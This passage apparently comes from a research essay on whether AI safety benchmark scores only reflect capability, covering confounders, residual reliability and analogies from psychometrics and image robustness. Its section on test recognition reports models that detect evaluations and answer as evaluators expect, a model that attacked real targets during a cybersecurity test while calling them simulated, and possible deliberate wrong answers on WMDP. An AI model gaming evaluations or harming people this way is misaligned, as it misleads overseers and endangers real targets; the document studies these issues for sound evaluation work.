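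Differences in safety effort are unlikely to explain the correlation, because effort doesn't seem to follow capability closely in the 2024 sample. The sample's eight Qwen 1.5 chat models came from one company within a few months and presumably had similar safety training, yet their capability scores cover most of the sample's range. The correlation of 0.70 among base models, which have had no chat training, is further evidence against this explanation.

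A weaker correlation takes much less confounding to explain. Wang and colleagues' larger sample gave a correlation of 0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. A confounder that correlated at 0.58 with each of them would be enough to produce that. Such a confounder is quite possible in a sample with many developers and a wider spread of release dates, particularly for refusal, which developers deliberately train. shash42's objection is therefore much more persuasive for refusal and conduct than for moral knowledge or reading.

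Release date was also a smaller problem in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study than in newer ones, because the open models they tested came out within about a year of one another. A study that combines models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 includes several generations of safety training.

### Compute and capability were almost inseparable in 2024

Training compute, unlike safety effort, could explain the correlation between capability and benchmark scores. In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between compute and the capability score for both base and chat models, although one of their charts gives 0.94. If compute also correlated with ETHICS scores at about 0.85, it could produce the ETHICS result by itself. This could happen, for example, if training on more text exposes a model to more writing about what people consider right and wrong, whether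 or not the model reasons any better.

A common way to separate two possible causes is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely *x* and *y* move together after holding *z* fixed:

partial correlation = (r<sub>xy</sub> − r<sub>xz</sub>r<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>yz</sub>²)).

Scores on the reading test QuALITY correlate with capability at 0.89 and with compute at 0.92. The correlation with capability falls to 0.06 when compute is held fixed, while the correlation with compute is still 0.51 when capability is held fixed. Compute therefore appears to be the real cause. But swapping the two original correlations, a change of only 0.03 in each, would reverse this result, and with about two dozen models, sampling error is far larger than 0.03.

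When two possible causes correlate at 0.96, the variance of each one's estimated effect is about 13 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.96²) ≈ 13). Twenty-six models therefore provide about as much information about the separate effects of compute and capability as two models would if compute and capability were uncorrelated.

The number of parameters is easier to separate from capability. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but it scored slightly higher in a chart of chat models. Meta trained the smaller model on around 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, so by the usual formula their training used similar amounts of compute, 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

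In an appendix on the Llama 3.1 models, Ren and colleagues report that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on particular safety benchmarks, which they do not name. They suggest training data, optimisation and architecture as reasons. This is a good reason not to treat size as capability, but it does not help to separate capability from compute, because they found that compute still tracked capability closely.

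### Compute is a weaker guide to capability in newer models

Developers have since found ways to get much more capability from the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then described each model's capability as

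*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data.

Estimating *k* raises the same confounding problem as the safety correlations, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. To address this, Ho and colleagues fitted a separate line to each of three Llama families, since models within each family share a training recipe, and got an average *k* of 0.168. Using that value, they found that *b* rises by about 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a given level of capability shrinks by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6, each year.

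The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50 across the three families. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the reduction higher, at 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that this result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute inefficiently. Without them, the commenter expected a result close to earlier ones.

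Even the central estimate of 6 helps explain why compute and capability were so hard to separate in 2024. Compute in that sample varied about a thousandfold, which corresponds to 0.168 × ln 1000, or 1.16 units of capability. A year of better algorithms adds only 0.168 × ln 6, or about 0.3. If these two contributions varied evenly and independently over those ranges, compute and capability would correlate at 0.97, almost exactly what Ren and colleagues found.

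In a sample where compute varies only tenfold and release dates span two years, compute contributes 0.39 units and algorithms 0.59, and the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.55 between compute and the capability score. The true figure would probably be higher because newer models also tend to use more compute, but compute would no longer be a close substitute for the capability score.

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with this. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He said that compute reflects the pace of the frontier less accurately than outsiders expect, and that better algorithms produced many recent gains. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) passes on a clarification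 that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

Some models have also differed in capability without a matching difference in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists both figures for several models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, which is lower than o1.

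The difference between GPT-4o and o1 comes largely from training method, since o1 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

When models with similar compute differ in capability, researchers can check whether a safety score correlates with capability or with compute. But the extra capability now comes from the stage of training that also teaches models to refuse requests and be honest, so the effects of capability and safety training are harder to separate. If o1 is safer than GPT-4o, the reason could be that it reasons better, or that OpenAI trained it differently on safety at the same time.

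Compute and algorithms also don't always act separately. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a change to a model's architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The improvement at the larger scale requires both the new architecture and the compute, so any division of credit between them depends on an arbitrary rule.

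### Which capability?

"Capability" also combines several abilities, and a safety benchmark can correlate more strongly with some of them than with others. The table gives more results from the appendix where Ren and colleagues score mathematics (two benchmarks), knowledge (three) and common sense (seven) separately.

| Safety benchmark | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
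| TruthfulQA MC1 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE (altered language tasks) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AdvDemonstration (misleading examples in the prompt) | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| WMDP biosecurity | −0.69 | −0.95 | −0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| RuLES (following simple rules) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.36 |

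The choice of capability score can decide whether a benchmark counts as correlated with capability. AdvGLUE's correlation is below the 0.40 cut-off for mathematics and well above it for knowledge. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, because it pulls correlations toward zero and a score built from only two benchmarks has more of it. Most of the correlations with mathematics are closer to zero.

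Measurement error does not explain the CrowS-Pairs results. The benchmark's correlation is near zero for knowledge but 0.31 for mathematics, where measurement error should have weakened it more. Reasoning may help a model avoid stereotypes while knowing more facts does not. The difference may also be due to chance, because the figures come from only about two dozen models and CrowS-Pairs stands out among fifteen benchmarks. In either case, "stereotyping is weakly related to capability" is a poor summary of the three correlations.

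The distinction has become more important as developers specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the reverse. A model's mix of skills can therefore indicate who made it. If safety scores correlated with coding ability across these models, the reason might be that coding skill promotes safety, or only that Anthropic's models are good at coding and have had Anthropic's safety training.

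### Models that recognise a test

A newer explanation is that capable models detect when someone is testing them. According to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models can often detect tests, and that a model that does may give the answers its evaluators expect.

An invented example shows how recognition could create a correlation. Three models behave safely 70% of the time in ordinary use. From least to most capable, they recognise a test 10%, 40% and 80% of the time, and they always behave safely when they do. Each model's score is

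70% + recognition rate × 30%,

which gives 73%, 82% and 94%. The correlation with capability is 1, although the three models are equally safe in use. Unlike the other confounders, recognition makes the score wrong as a measure of safety. Safety training that improves with a developer's budget at least makes the model safer for its users.

Evaluators already disagree about this. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. When the two organisations investigated, they found much less of this behaviour in newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious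 because they recognised the evaluation. Either explanation would lead to the same improvement in test scores, so evaluators cannot use the scores to choose between them.

Recognizing that an action is harmful does not always stop a model from taking it. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in models from other developers.

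If the three models in the example behaved safely only half the time when they suspected a simulation, their scores would be 68%, 62% and 54%, and the correlation would be −1. Test recognition can therefore bias a correlation in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since the model's belief that it is in one may be mistaken or just convenient.

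Test recognition mainly affects tests of conduct. A model that recognises QuALITY as a test still has to understand the passage, so recognition does little to explain the high correlations for reading and moral knowledge. But on WMDP, a model could recognise the test and deliberately give wrong answers, which would count as safer.

### Designs that separate the causes

Researchers can separate many of these causes by comparing models that differ in fewer ways.

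| Comparison | What it holds constant | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions (checkpoints) from one training run | Developer, size, training recipe | Compute from capability |
| One model family at several sizes | Developer, recipe, approximate date | Size and compute from capability |
| One base model with and without safety training | Developer, pretraining, size | Safety training from any change it makes to capability |
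| Equal compute, different training methods | Compute | Capability from direct effects of the method |
| One task with and without signs of a test | The model | Recognition from other effects of the changed wording |

Checkpoints from pretraining cannot hold a useful conversation, so their conduct is hard to test. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same short course of chat training and then run the safety tests. If refusal rates rose from earlier to later checkpoints, extra safety effort could not be the reason, because every checkpoint would have had the same amount.

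Comparing models within a family removes differences between developers but leaves few models to compare. In a family with four sizes, safety scores have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking the models in the same order as capability scores, even if the two are unrelated. The chance of this happening in all of three such families is 1 in 13,824. Researchers should therefore calculate a correlation within each family and combine the results, instead of pooling the models first. Ren and colleagues could start with the scores they already have for the Qwen 1.5 and Llama families.

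Few studies from 2025 and 2026 use these designs for safety. Ho and colleagues' analysis of the three Llama families carefully compares models with the same recipe, but it concerns capability. The nearest equivalent for safety is *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which separates training stage from model family for one behaviour. Nobody appears to have done the same for the range of benchmarks in the 2024 study.

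The most informative experiment would test several sizes of one base model, each with and without safety training. In the earlier example of three models trained to refuse harmful requests, the training added 20 points to the weakest model's refusal rate and 60 to the strongest's. Researchers who compared only the average rates before and after would credit the training with 40 points and miss that its effect depended on capability. An experiment that matched models on capability would also fail to show this if the matched models were all weak or all strong.

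## Does subtracting capability leave anything but noise?

Comparing copies of a model with and without safety training requires access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have. An easier approach is to take published scores and subtract the part of each model's safety score that its capability score predicts, which leaves a residual safety score. The residual is positive for a model that is safer than others of similar capability and negative for one that is less safe, so it appears to measure differential safety progress. Image researchers do a similar subtraction to calculate what they call effective robustness.

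The objection is that when capability predicts most of the differences in safety scores, the remaining differences are small and may be mostly measurement error. Ranking models by their residual scores would then be close to random.

Let S be the safety score and C the capability score, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they correlate at r, the straight line that best predicts S from C is rC, so

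residual safety score = S − rC.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a model scores 1.0 on capability and 1.1 on safety. The line predicts a safety score of 0.8, so the residual is 0.3. The residuals have a variance of 1 − r² = 0.36, so their standard deviation is 0.6. This model is therefore half a residual standard deviation safer than its capability predicts.

Partial correlations, like the one that held compute fixed for QuALITY, are correlations between two sets of residuals, so anything that makes residuals unreliable also makes partial correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues calculate theirs from ranks. They replace every score with the model's rank, fit a line from capability rank to each of the other two rankings, and correlate the residuals.

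### The reliability of a residual

Since S has a variance of 1, its errors have a variance of 1 − rel<sub>S</sub>, where rel<sub>S</sub> is its reliability, the share of variance that reflects real differences between models. The errors in C have a variance of 1 − rel<sub>C</sub>, and multiplying C by r multiplies that variance by r². If the two sets of errors are independent, their variances add up. Dividing the total by the variance of the residual gives the share that is error, so

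reliability of residual = 1 − [(1 − rel<sub>S</sub>) + r²(1 − rel<sub>C</sub>)] / (1 − r²).

Subtracting capability from a safety score removes the variance that the two scores share, but it leaves all the error in the safety score and adds some of the error in the capability score. The more strongly the two scores correlate, the larger the share of error in what remains.

| Correlation with capability | Reliabilities 0.70 (safety) and 0.95 (capability) | Reliabilities 0.90 and 0.95 | Reliabilities 0.98 and 0.99 |
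|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | not possible | 0.26 | 0.85 |

(One cell is empty because measurement error limits how strongly two scores can correlate. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.95, the limit is about 0.82.)

A reliability of 0.95 is realistic for a capability score that combines many tests. The twelve benchmarks used by Ren and colleagues correlate with one another at 0.675 on average for chat models. The standard formula for the reliability of k combined tests with average correlation m is km / (1 + (k − 1)m), which gives 0.96 for these benchmarks.

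The "only noise" objection is nearly right for a safety benchmark of mediocre precision with a capability correlation of 0.8, where 92% of the variance left after subtracting capability is error. It is wrong for a very precise benchmark, even at a correlation of 0.9. The capability correlation alone does not show which case applies.

A difference between someone's scores in two subjects can fail to repeat on another version of the same test. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (2011), Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman divided the mathematics and science questions from an American exam for prospective primary school teachers into three short versions, each with ten questions per subject. On the first version, 373 people scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, so they looked better at science. On the other two versions, only 49% and 50% of them scored higher in science. This was partly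 because the mathematics questions were slightly easier on average, but ten questions were also far too few to measure the difference between two related abilities.

### Estimating a benchmark's reliability

Using the formula requires knowing the reliabilities, which benchmark designers seldom publish. Methods for estimating them differ in which errors they capture.

The simplest estimate of reliability uses the number of questions. For a model that passes a share p of k independent questions, luck alone gives the score a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Reliability is 1 minus the ratio of that variance to the observed variance in scores between models.

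*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios in which good behaviour, such as admitting an error or accepting shutdown, has a downside. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%, with a standard deviation of about 13.4 points. With 904 pass-or-fail scenarios, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the reliability is about 0.99 by this method.

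Even a short test can be reliable if models differ enough. In the study by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm scored each model on only 44 harmful tasks, so chance could give each score a standard error of up to 7.5 points. But the models' safety scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so reliability was roughly 0.87 or higher. The same 44 tasks would be almost useless for comparing models whose true scores were within a few points of each other.

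Another way to estimate reliability is to split the questions into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. The correlation h between the halves understates the reliability of the full test, because each half is shorter, so the full test's estimated reliability is 2h / (1 + h). The halves of Wang and colleagues' blackmail and leaking scenarios correlated at 0.70, which implies 0.82 for the full set. Tests of language models can be much more reliable. *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models cognitive tests designed for humans, reports reliabilities of 0.869 to 0.999 from split halves or alternative versions, except for one test at 0.515.

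Splitting a single run cannot detect errors that affect the whole run. A model may answer differently the next day because of random sampling or because the company hosting it has changed something. Measuring this variation requires running the benchmark again and comparing each model's scores. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and note that their intervals exclude this variation.

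Prompt wording is another source of error. Researchers can estimate it by writing several versions of each prompt that mean the same thing and measuring how much one model's score varies across them. Parikh's sycophancy results changed considerably with a different neutral question as the baseline, so this error can be large.

An invented example shows how much it matters to count all three sources of error. Suppose the standard deviation between models' scores is 10 points, and the errors have standard deviations of 3 points from the choice of questions, 2 from reruns and 4 from wording. A researcher who considered only the choice of questions would estimate a reliability of 1 − 9/100, or 0.91. Counting all three lowers the estimate to 1 − 29/100, or 0.71. If the safety score's correlation with capability is 0.8 and the capability score has a reliability of 0.95, the residual's reliability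 is 0.66 under the first estimate and 0.11 under the second.

### A line fitted to 26 models

The formula also takes r as known, but researchers have to estimate it from a sample. With 26 independent models and a correlation of 0.8, the slope has a standard error of √(0.36/24), or about 0.12.

This error barely affects a model of average capability, but it matters for the most and least capable models. For a model two standard deviations above average, the predicted safety score has a standard error of about 0.27, including the uncertainty about the average, which is nearly half the standard deviation of the residuals. A small change in the fitted line could move such a model from safer than expected to less safe than expected. For a new model three standard deviations above average, the standard error is about 0.38, and the prediction also assumes that the trend continues beyond most of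 the sample.

In the worst case considered earlier, where each of the eight developers in the 2024 sample counts as a single model, the standard error of the slope would double to 0.24.

The trend may not be straight either. No model can score above 100%, so safety scores tend to flatten as they approach it. A straight line then predicts scores that are too high for the most capable models, and they all get negative residuals for a reason unrelated to their safety. Using ranks avoids this problem but discards the size of the differences between scores.

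### When is a separate score worth reporting?

Test developers face a similar problem when they report separate scores for the sections of an exam. A section score may be so noisy, and so similar to the total, that the total better estimates the ability the section is supposed to measure. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes that a section score adds value only if it correlates more strongly with the true section ability than the total score does.

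This has a simple equivalent for safety benchmarks. If the errors in S and C are independent, the safety score correlates with the true safety property at √rel<sub>S</sub>, and the capability score correlates with it at r / √rel<sub>S</sub>. The first is larger exactly when

rel<sub>S</sub> > r.

A benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.82, as ETHICS does, therefore needs a reliability above 0.82. Below that, a model's capability score would predict its score on a perfectly reliable version of ETHICS better than its actual ETHICS score would.

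Many exam sections fail the test. Sinharay and colleagues found that only mathematics passed out of the teaching exam's four 30-question sections. They also describe a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no section score that added value. Large safety benchmarks should pass more often because they have many more questions than a typical exam section. However, *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method relies on sample estimates and ignores their uncertainty. This is a particular problem for safety benchmarks because studies of them often have about two dozen models, whereas the teaching exam had several thousand candidates.

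A benchmark can pass the test and still have an unreliable residual. If the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.95 and the correlation is 0.8, the benchmark passes comfortably, but error makes up more than a third of the variance in its residual. Sinharay and colleagues say that Haberman expected residuals from existing educational tests to have low reliability.

Low reliability also limits what a safety score can predict. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that adding an exam section's score to the total score cannot raise the explained share of an outcome's variance by more than the reliability of the residual. By the same reasoning, if a safety score's residual has a reliability of 0.26, adding the safety score to the capability score can explain at most another 26% of the variance in, say, harmful incidents per million uses. If the reliability is 0.08, the limit is 8%.

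When a section score is noisy, test developers often combine it with the total score rather than subtracting the total. One candidate in the teaching exam scored 12 in mathematics, well below the average of 19.4, but had a total close to average. Her estimated true mathematics score was 13.1 based on her mathematics score alone, 18.3 based on her total alone, and 14.4 based on the best combination of the two. On all four sections, the combined estimate was more accurate than an estimate from either score alone. Likewise, if a hospital wants to know how often a model makes prescription errors and the available safety test is short, the model's capability score can improve the estimate. Subtracting capability instead tests whether the model is safer than others of similar capability.

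### Safety that works through capability

Even a perfectly measured residual can mislead, because subtracting capability also removes real safety. Suppose a weak model makes a dangerous error in 40% of cases and a strong one in 5%, and both lie exactly on the trend line, so their residuals are zero. Another, equally weak model makes dangerous errors in 35% of cases. Its residual is five points better than zero, so it ranks above the strong model, although it makes seven times as many dangerous errors.

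This ranking may be a reasonable way to assign credit, since the developer of the second weak model achieved something that capability did not predict, but it is the wrong ranking for a user choosing a model. Noise does not cause this over-correction, so a longer test would only produce the same ranking more consistently.

Subtraction can also reward a developer for damaging a model. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse some harmless biology and chemistry questions in the capability tests, which lowers its capability score by one standard deviation. If its safety score stays the same and r is 0.8, its residual rises by 0.8, or 1.3 times the standard deviation of the residuals. A developer could get the same increase by deliberately making the model fail mathematics questions.

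Psychologists have run into this problem when studying metacognition, people's ability to judge their own performance. They often control for how well people do the task itself because they think better performance distorts the measure. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the result "may just as easily introduce bias instead of removing it". Whether to subtract performance depends on what causes what, which a correlation does not show. Subtracting capability from a safety benchmark makes sense if capability inflates the score without making the model safer, but if capability prevents the harm, subtracting it removes part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

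### Capability that survives the subtraction

The opposite fault is under-correction, in which some capability remains in the residual. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, so they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a statistically significant correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the noisy control left a spurious correlation in 92% of cases.

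A capability score is also a noisy measure. Suppose a "safety" benchmark measures only capability, and that its score S and the capability score C, both standardized, each have a reliability of 0.9. They correlate at 0.9, so the residual is S − 0.9C. Both scores contain the same amount of true capability, so the subtraction removes only nine tenths of it. The residual's covariance with true capability is √0.9 × 0.1, or 0.095, and its standard deviation is √0.19, or 0.436, so it correlates with true capability at about 0.22. A more capable model will still tend to have a higher residual safety score, even though the benchmark doesn't measure safety.

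A larger sample makes it easier to detect capability that the correction failed to remove and mistake it for something new. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly conclude that one measure predicts an outcome beyond another, using the usual 5% significance level. With 30 observations, underlying correlations of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8, the error rate is 7%. With 30,000 observations, it is 25% even when the correlations are only 0.2, and 76% if the reliability is only 0.4. This suggests that under-correction is a smaller worry than imprecision for studies of about 26 models, but under-correction will matter relatively more as researchers pool results from hundreds of models.

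Westfall and Yarkoni also criticise the common argument that two measures capture different things if each predicts an outcome when the other is held constant. Two noisy measures of the same property will often pass this test, because each corrects some of the other's errors. With 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, they lead to the wrong conclusion more than 65% of the time. So if ETHICS and MMLU each helped to predict harmful behaviour, that would not show that ETHICS measures anything beyond capability.

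When measurement error causes under-correction, dividing the slope by the reliability of the capability score makes the subtraction complete. In the example, the slope becomes 0.9/0.9 = 1, and S − C contains only errors. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the errors and the relationships together. When there is only one measure of a property, they suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities to see whether the conclusion holds.

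Subtracting capability does not remove the influence of abilities that the capability score omits. Wang and colleagues warn that their adjusted results account only for the static knowledge that MMLU and GPQA test. That measure correlates at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, which leaves most of the variation in that kind of ability unexplained. An agent-safety score could therefore still reflect a great deal of planning or tool-using skill after the subtraction, and readers might mistake that skill for safety.

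### What does a residual measure?

Psychologists call this kind of subtraction partialling. *The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) argues that its most neglected danger is that nobody knows what the remainder represents. A test score gets its meaning from the test's questions, but no set of questions corresponds to the remainder.

In one of their examples, 332 prison inmates completed a questionnaire on proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and aims at some gain, and reactive aggression, which responds to a threat. Each scale had a reliability of 0.89, and the two correlated at 0.80. The researchers compared how each scale related to 14 measures of personality and psychopathy. The two patterns had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. After the researchers subtracted each scale from the other, the similarity between what remained, the residuals, fell to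 0.02. Subtraction removed proactive aggression's relation to fearlessness and produced a relation to coldheartedness that the original scale had lacked. The proactive residual's pattern had a similarity of only 0.41 to that of the original proactive scale, compared with 0.98 for the original reactive scale.

Lynam and colleagues give a formula for a residual's reliability that treats the subtracted score as free of error. For two scales with reliabilities of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives a residual reliability of 0.54. Including the errors in both scales lowers this to 0.29, so the problem is worse than their example suggests. A later review, *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores* (Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues, 2023), describes partialing as fraught with undesirable consequences when the predictors are correlated.

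If a score's correlation with general capability is r, its correlation with its own residual is √(1 − r²). For ETHICS, r is 0.82 and the correlation with the residual is 0.57, so a model's residual would be only a moderate guide to its original score. The residual might reflect moral judgement, a tendency to give cautious answers, or skill with the answer format. On TruthfulQA, it could reflect how often a model declines to commit itself. Researchers who publish a residual should therefore give it its own name and collect evidence of what it measures, instead of relying on evidence about the original benchmark. They should also publish the original score beside it, as Lynam and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see what the subtraction changed.

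### Do language models' residuals carry stable information?

The best-known evidence that something systematic remains comes from capability tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second component in benchmark scores after removing the dominant one. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second has positive weights on tests of agents that use computers and do office work, and negative weights on video understanding, visual prediction and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on the second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

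Random error would be unlikely to put five models from one company at the top, and the pattern matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. But the component is only borderline significant, because Epoch AI's parallel analysis found it barely larger than the components that appear in random data of the same shape. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from similar models, which could strengthen a pattern shared by one company's products.

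Other analyses disagree about whether there is a second component:

- Zhu found only one in the 2026 leaderboard data. The dominant component was more than five times the size expected from random data, and no other component exceeded that threshold.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.
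- *CogBattery* found two across 54 models, but the second was only modestly larger than chance (2.22 compared with 1.82), and it disappeared when the analysis used only 12 key measures.

Finding one component does not show that the rest is noise. These methods detect variation that several tests share. If only one benchmark in the set measures honesty, real differences in honesty will not form a component of their own, and the analysis cannot distinguish them from error without a separate estimate of reliability.

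*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared 14 models on 950 metrics and found one component that explained 80% of the variance. The typical deviation from that component was 0.082, about three times the median measurement error of 0.027, so the remaining fifth was mostly real. It consisted of many small patterns rather than a single second ability. The study also tried another measure of capability, which ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Switching measures still changed 30% of the study's verdicts on individual metrics, so the residuals can depend noticeably on how capability is measured.

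The evidence for several distinct properties is stronger for safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them across 134 models. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three is how strictly a model refuses requests, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones at the other. Another, which includes TruthfulQA, has a correlation of 0.01 with this refusal factor.

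Capability cannot explain both factors. If one property correlates with capability at 0.81, as multiple-choice TruthfulQA did in 2024, a property unrelated to it can correlate with capability at no more than √(1 − 0.81²), or 0.59. At least 65% of the variance in refusal strictness would then have some other source. Several benchmarks share this factor, so measurement error in any one of them cannot account for it. But refusal tests already had low or moderate correlations with capability, so this evidence of information beyond capability comes from the tests to which the objection applied least.

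Petrova and Burden provide a harder test, because their overall alignment score correlates at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index across 19 models. For comparison, Epoch AI reports a median of 0.90 for the benchmarks that make up the index. Petrova and Burden also report a reliability of 0.978 for their score, based on how consistently models score across different behaviours. If the capability index has a reliability of 0.95, the formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the residual. The correlation is uncertain with so few models, but even at 0.885, the top of its approximate 95% interval, the residual would have a reliability of 0.72.

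These figures make noise a poor explanation for what remains. However, a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every conversation. If it favoured a certain tone, models that used that tone would score well across all the behaviours, and this would raise the reliability figure just as a real difference would. In a check of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated well with human raters' scores (0.84), but it and the raters often disagreed about which failures had occurred. The residual is probably stable, but whether it measures only alignment is less certain.

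### A test that would settle it

Researchers could test whether the residuals are only noise by splitting the safety benchmark into two halves, fitting a line for each half's scores against general capability, and correlating the two sets of residuals across models. If the residuals were only noise, the correlation would be close to zero.

Researchers also have to divide the capability tests. Suppose again that a benchmark measures only capability, and that each half has a reliability of 0.9. If researchers subtract the same capability score, also with a reliability of 0.9, from both halves, the errors in that score end up in both sets of residuals. The residuals will then correlate at 0.47, even though they contain only error and leftover capability. With a separate capability score for each half, the correlation is 0.05.

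Researchers need more models when the residual is less reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.63 between two versions of a residual, they need about 17 independent models. For a correlation of 0.26, they need about 115, more than any developer-balanced sample is likely to contain.

Residuals that repeat could still reflect answer format or an unmeasured skill, so they should also predict behaviour in a different kind of test. In the closest existing result, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for capability. Two residuals cannot correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a true correlation of 0.72 would require an average reliability of at least 0.72. Shared errors in the capability score are not a serious concern here, because resistance to jailbreaks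 correlated with capability at only 0.08, so the adjustment barely changed the jailbreak scores.

Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as agreement between two measures of one behaviour rather than as evidence of general safety. They found no significant correlation between any adjusted safety score and success on customer-service tasks; the strongest was 0.23. This is consistent with the scores measuring safety rather than competence. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it cannot rule out a substantial link.

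Nobody appears to have published both checks for a benchmark as closely tied to capability as ETHICS. The data would not be hard to collect. Researchers could calculate ETHICS residuals separately for each half of the test, then see whether models with high residuals in both halves are less likely to blackmail someone or leak information than equally capable models with low residuals.

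## What happened when image researchers subtracted accuracy from robustness?

Researchers have made a similar subtraction for image classifiers since 2019, using far more models. An image classifier assigns each picture to a category, such as "banana" or "payphone". It is robust if it stays accurate on pictures that differ from its training data, such as those a self-driving car's camera takes in falling snow. More accurate classifiers tend to be more robust, so researchers wanted to know whether a new method improved robustness itself or only accuracy.

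Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs corresponds to the capability score, and accuracy on altered or unusual photographs corresponds to the safety score.

### Noise, blur and snow

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures, each at five levels of severity. They scored every classifier against AlexNet, an early neural network. Corruption error is a classifier's error on the corrupted pictures as a percentage of AlexNet's. Relative corruption error first subtracts the errors that each network makes on clean pictures:

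relative corruption error = 100 × (classifier's corrupted error − its clean error) / (AlexNet's corrupted error − its clean error).
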